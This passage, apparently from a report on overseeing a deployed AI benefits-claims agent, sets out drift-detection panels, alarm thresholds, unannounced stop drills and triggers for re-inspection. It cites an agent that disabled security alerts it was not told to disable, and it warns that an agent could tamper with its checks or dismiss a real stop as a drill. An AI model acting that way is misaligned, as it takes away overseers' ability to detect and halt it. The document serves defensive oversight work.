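| Every working night | Run 100 fixed claims, each in two wordings, on the frozen twin and on a copy of the live agent with its current memory. | Five or more differences between twin and copy in a night, or 12 in a week |
| Every weekend | Run 200 recent live claims on the copy, as written and reworded. | More than 12 changed decisions in 1,000 pairs, counted every five weeks |
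| Every three months | Stop the live agent in a drill. | Any payment after the 60-second limit, or any unauthorised restart |
| Twice a year, unannounced | Repeat the stability test with new claims, and the stop tests under difficult conditions. | Any failure of the October pass marks |
| Every year | Repeat the full inspection, including the choice of claims and perturbations. | Any failure, or any assumption that no longer holds |

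The nightly panel uses all 400 runs that the seller allows per day. In October, two runs of the same text gave different decisions 0.5% of the time, so the twin and the copy should differ on about one of the 200 texts each night. Chance alone would produce five or more differences only about once in 280 nights.

Detecting a slower change requires the weekly count. Suppose a new memory reverses the agent's decision on one panel claim in both wordings. This adds two differences a night, for a total of about three, which is too few to trigger the nightly alarm. Over five nights, the total is about 15 instead of the usual five, and the weekly alarm would catch the change more than nine times out of ten. The same runs show whether rewording changes more of the copy's decisions than it used to. But 100 familiar claims can't represent the claims now arriving, so new estimates of the flip rate have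 to come from the weekend sample.

The agent must not be able to alter or switch off these checks. Infobae mentions a case in which a user told an agent at OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent thought the order covered security alerts, so it disabled them. The office should run the comparisons from an account that the claims agent can't use.

A live stop drill can reveal faults that a copy doesn't have, such as an outdated password at the bank or a second payment queue that nobody documented. It can also hurt claimants. Some payments may arrive late, others may go out twice after the restart, and a letter may promise money that the office has cancelled. The office can reduce these risks by:

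- holding the drill at 10:00 on a quiet day, eight hours before the payment system releases the money;
- paying the most urgent claims first, by another route;
- having caseworkers ready to take over, and a named person who can end the drill;
- comparing every claim, letter and payment before anyone restarts the agent.

A 30-minute stop would delay about 25 claims. The supervisor on duty shouldn't know the date, because the drill also tests whether that person is willing to press the button. The finance department and the bank may need a warning, and the inspector should record who received one.

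Four successful live drills in a year are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. They can add to the hundreds of stops on the test copy but can't replace them. The office should exclude the drills from the agent's memory where it can. Otherwise, the agent may build up a record of unnecessary stops and treat the next real order as another drill.

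Some events can't wait for the next date on the schedule. The office should order a full re-inspection after:

- a new version of the underlying model, or a change in how the agent's memory works;
- a new tool or permission that lets the agent pay, schedule or cancel money;
- a connection to another agent or a new payment system;
- a failed live drill, or a real stop that took too long;
- an alarm from the panel that the seller can't explain within a week.

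Smaller changes may need only part of the inspection. Richard and colleagues mention screening rules that determine which evidence remains valid after an update, and plans for approving a limited range of changes in advance. For the claims agent, a new line in the system prompt could require repeating the stability and obedience tests, but the forced stop's result would remain valid if nothing else had changed. A new savings limit would require new borderline claims and a caseworker's review of the perturbations. If daily claims rose above 400, the inspector would repeat the heavy-load stop test.

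The office also has to decide what happens if a result expires before anyone can repeat the test. It could send the affected claims to caseworkers, as it would after a failure, or let the owner extend the result once for a fixed period, with written reasons. If the owner can keep extending the result without new evidence, the expiry date has no effect.
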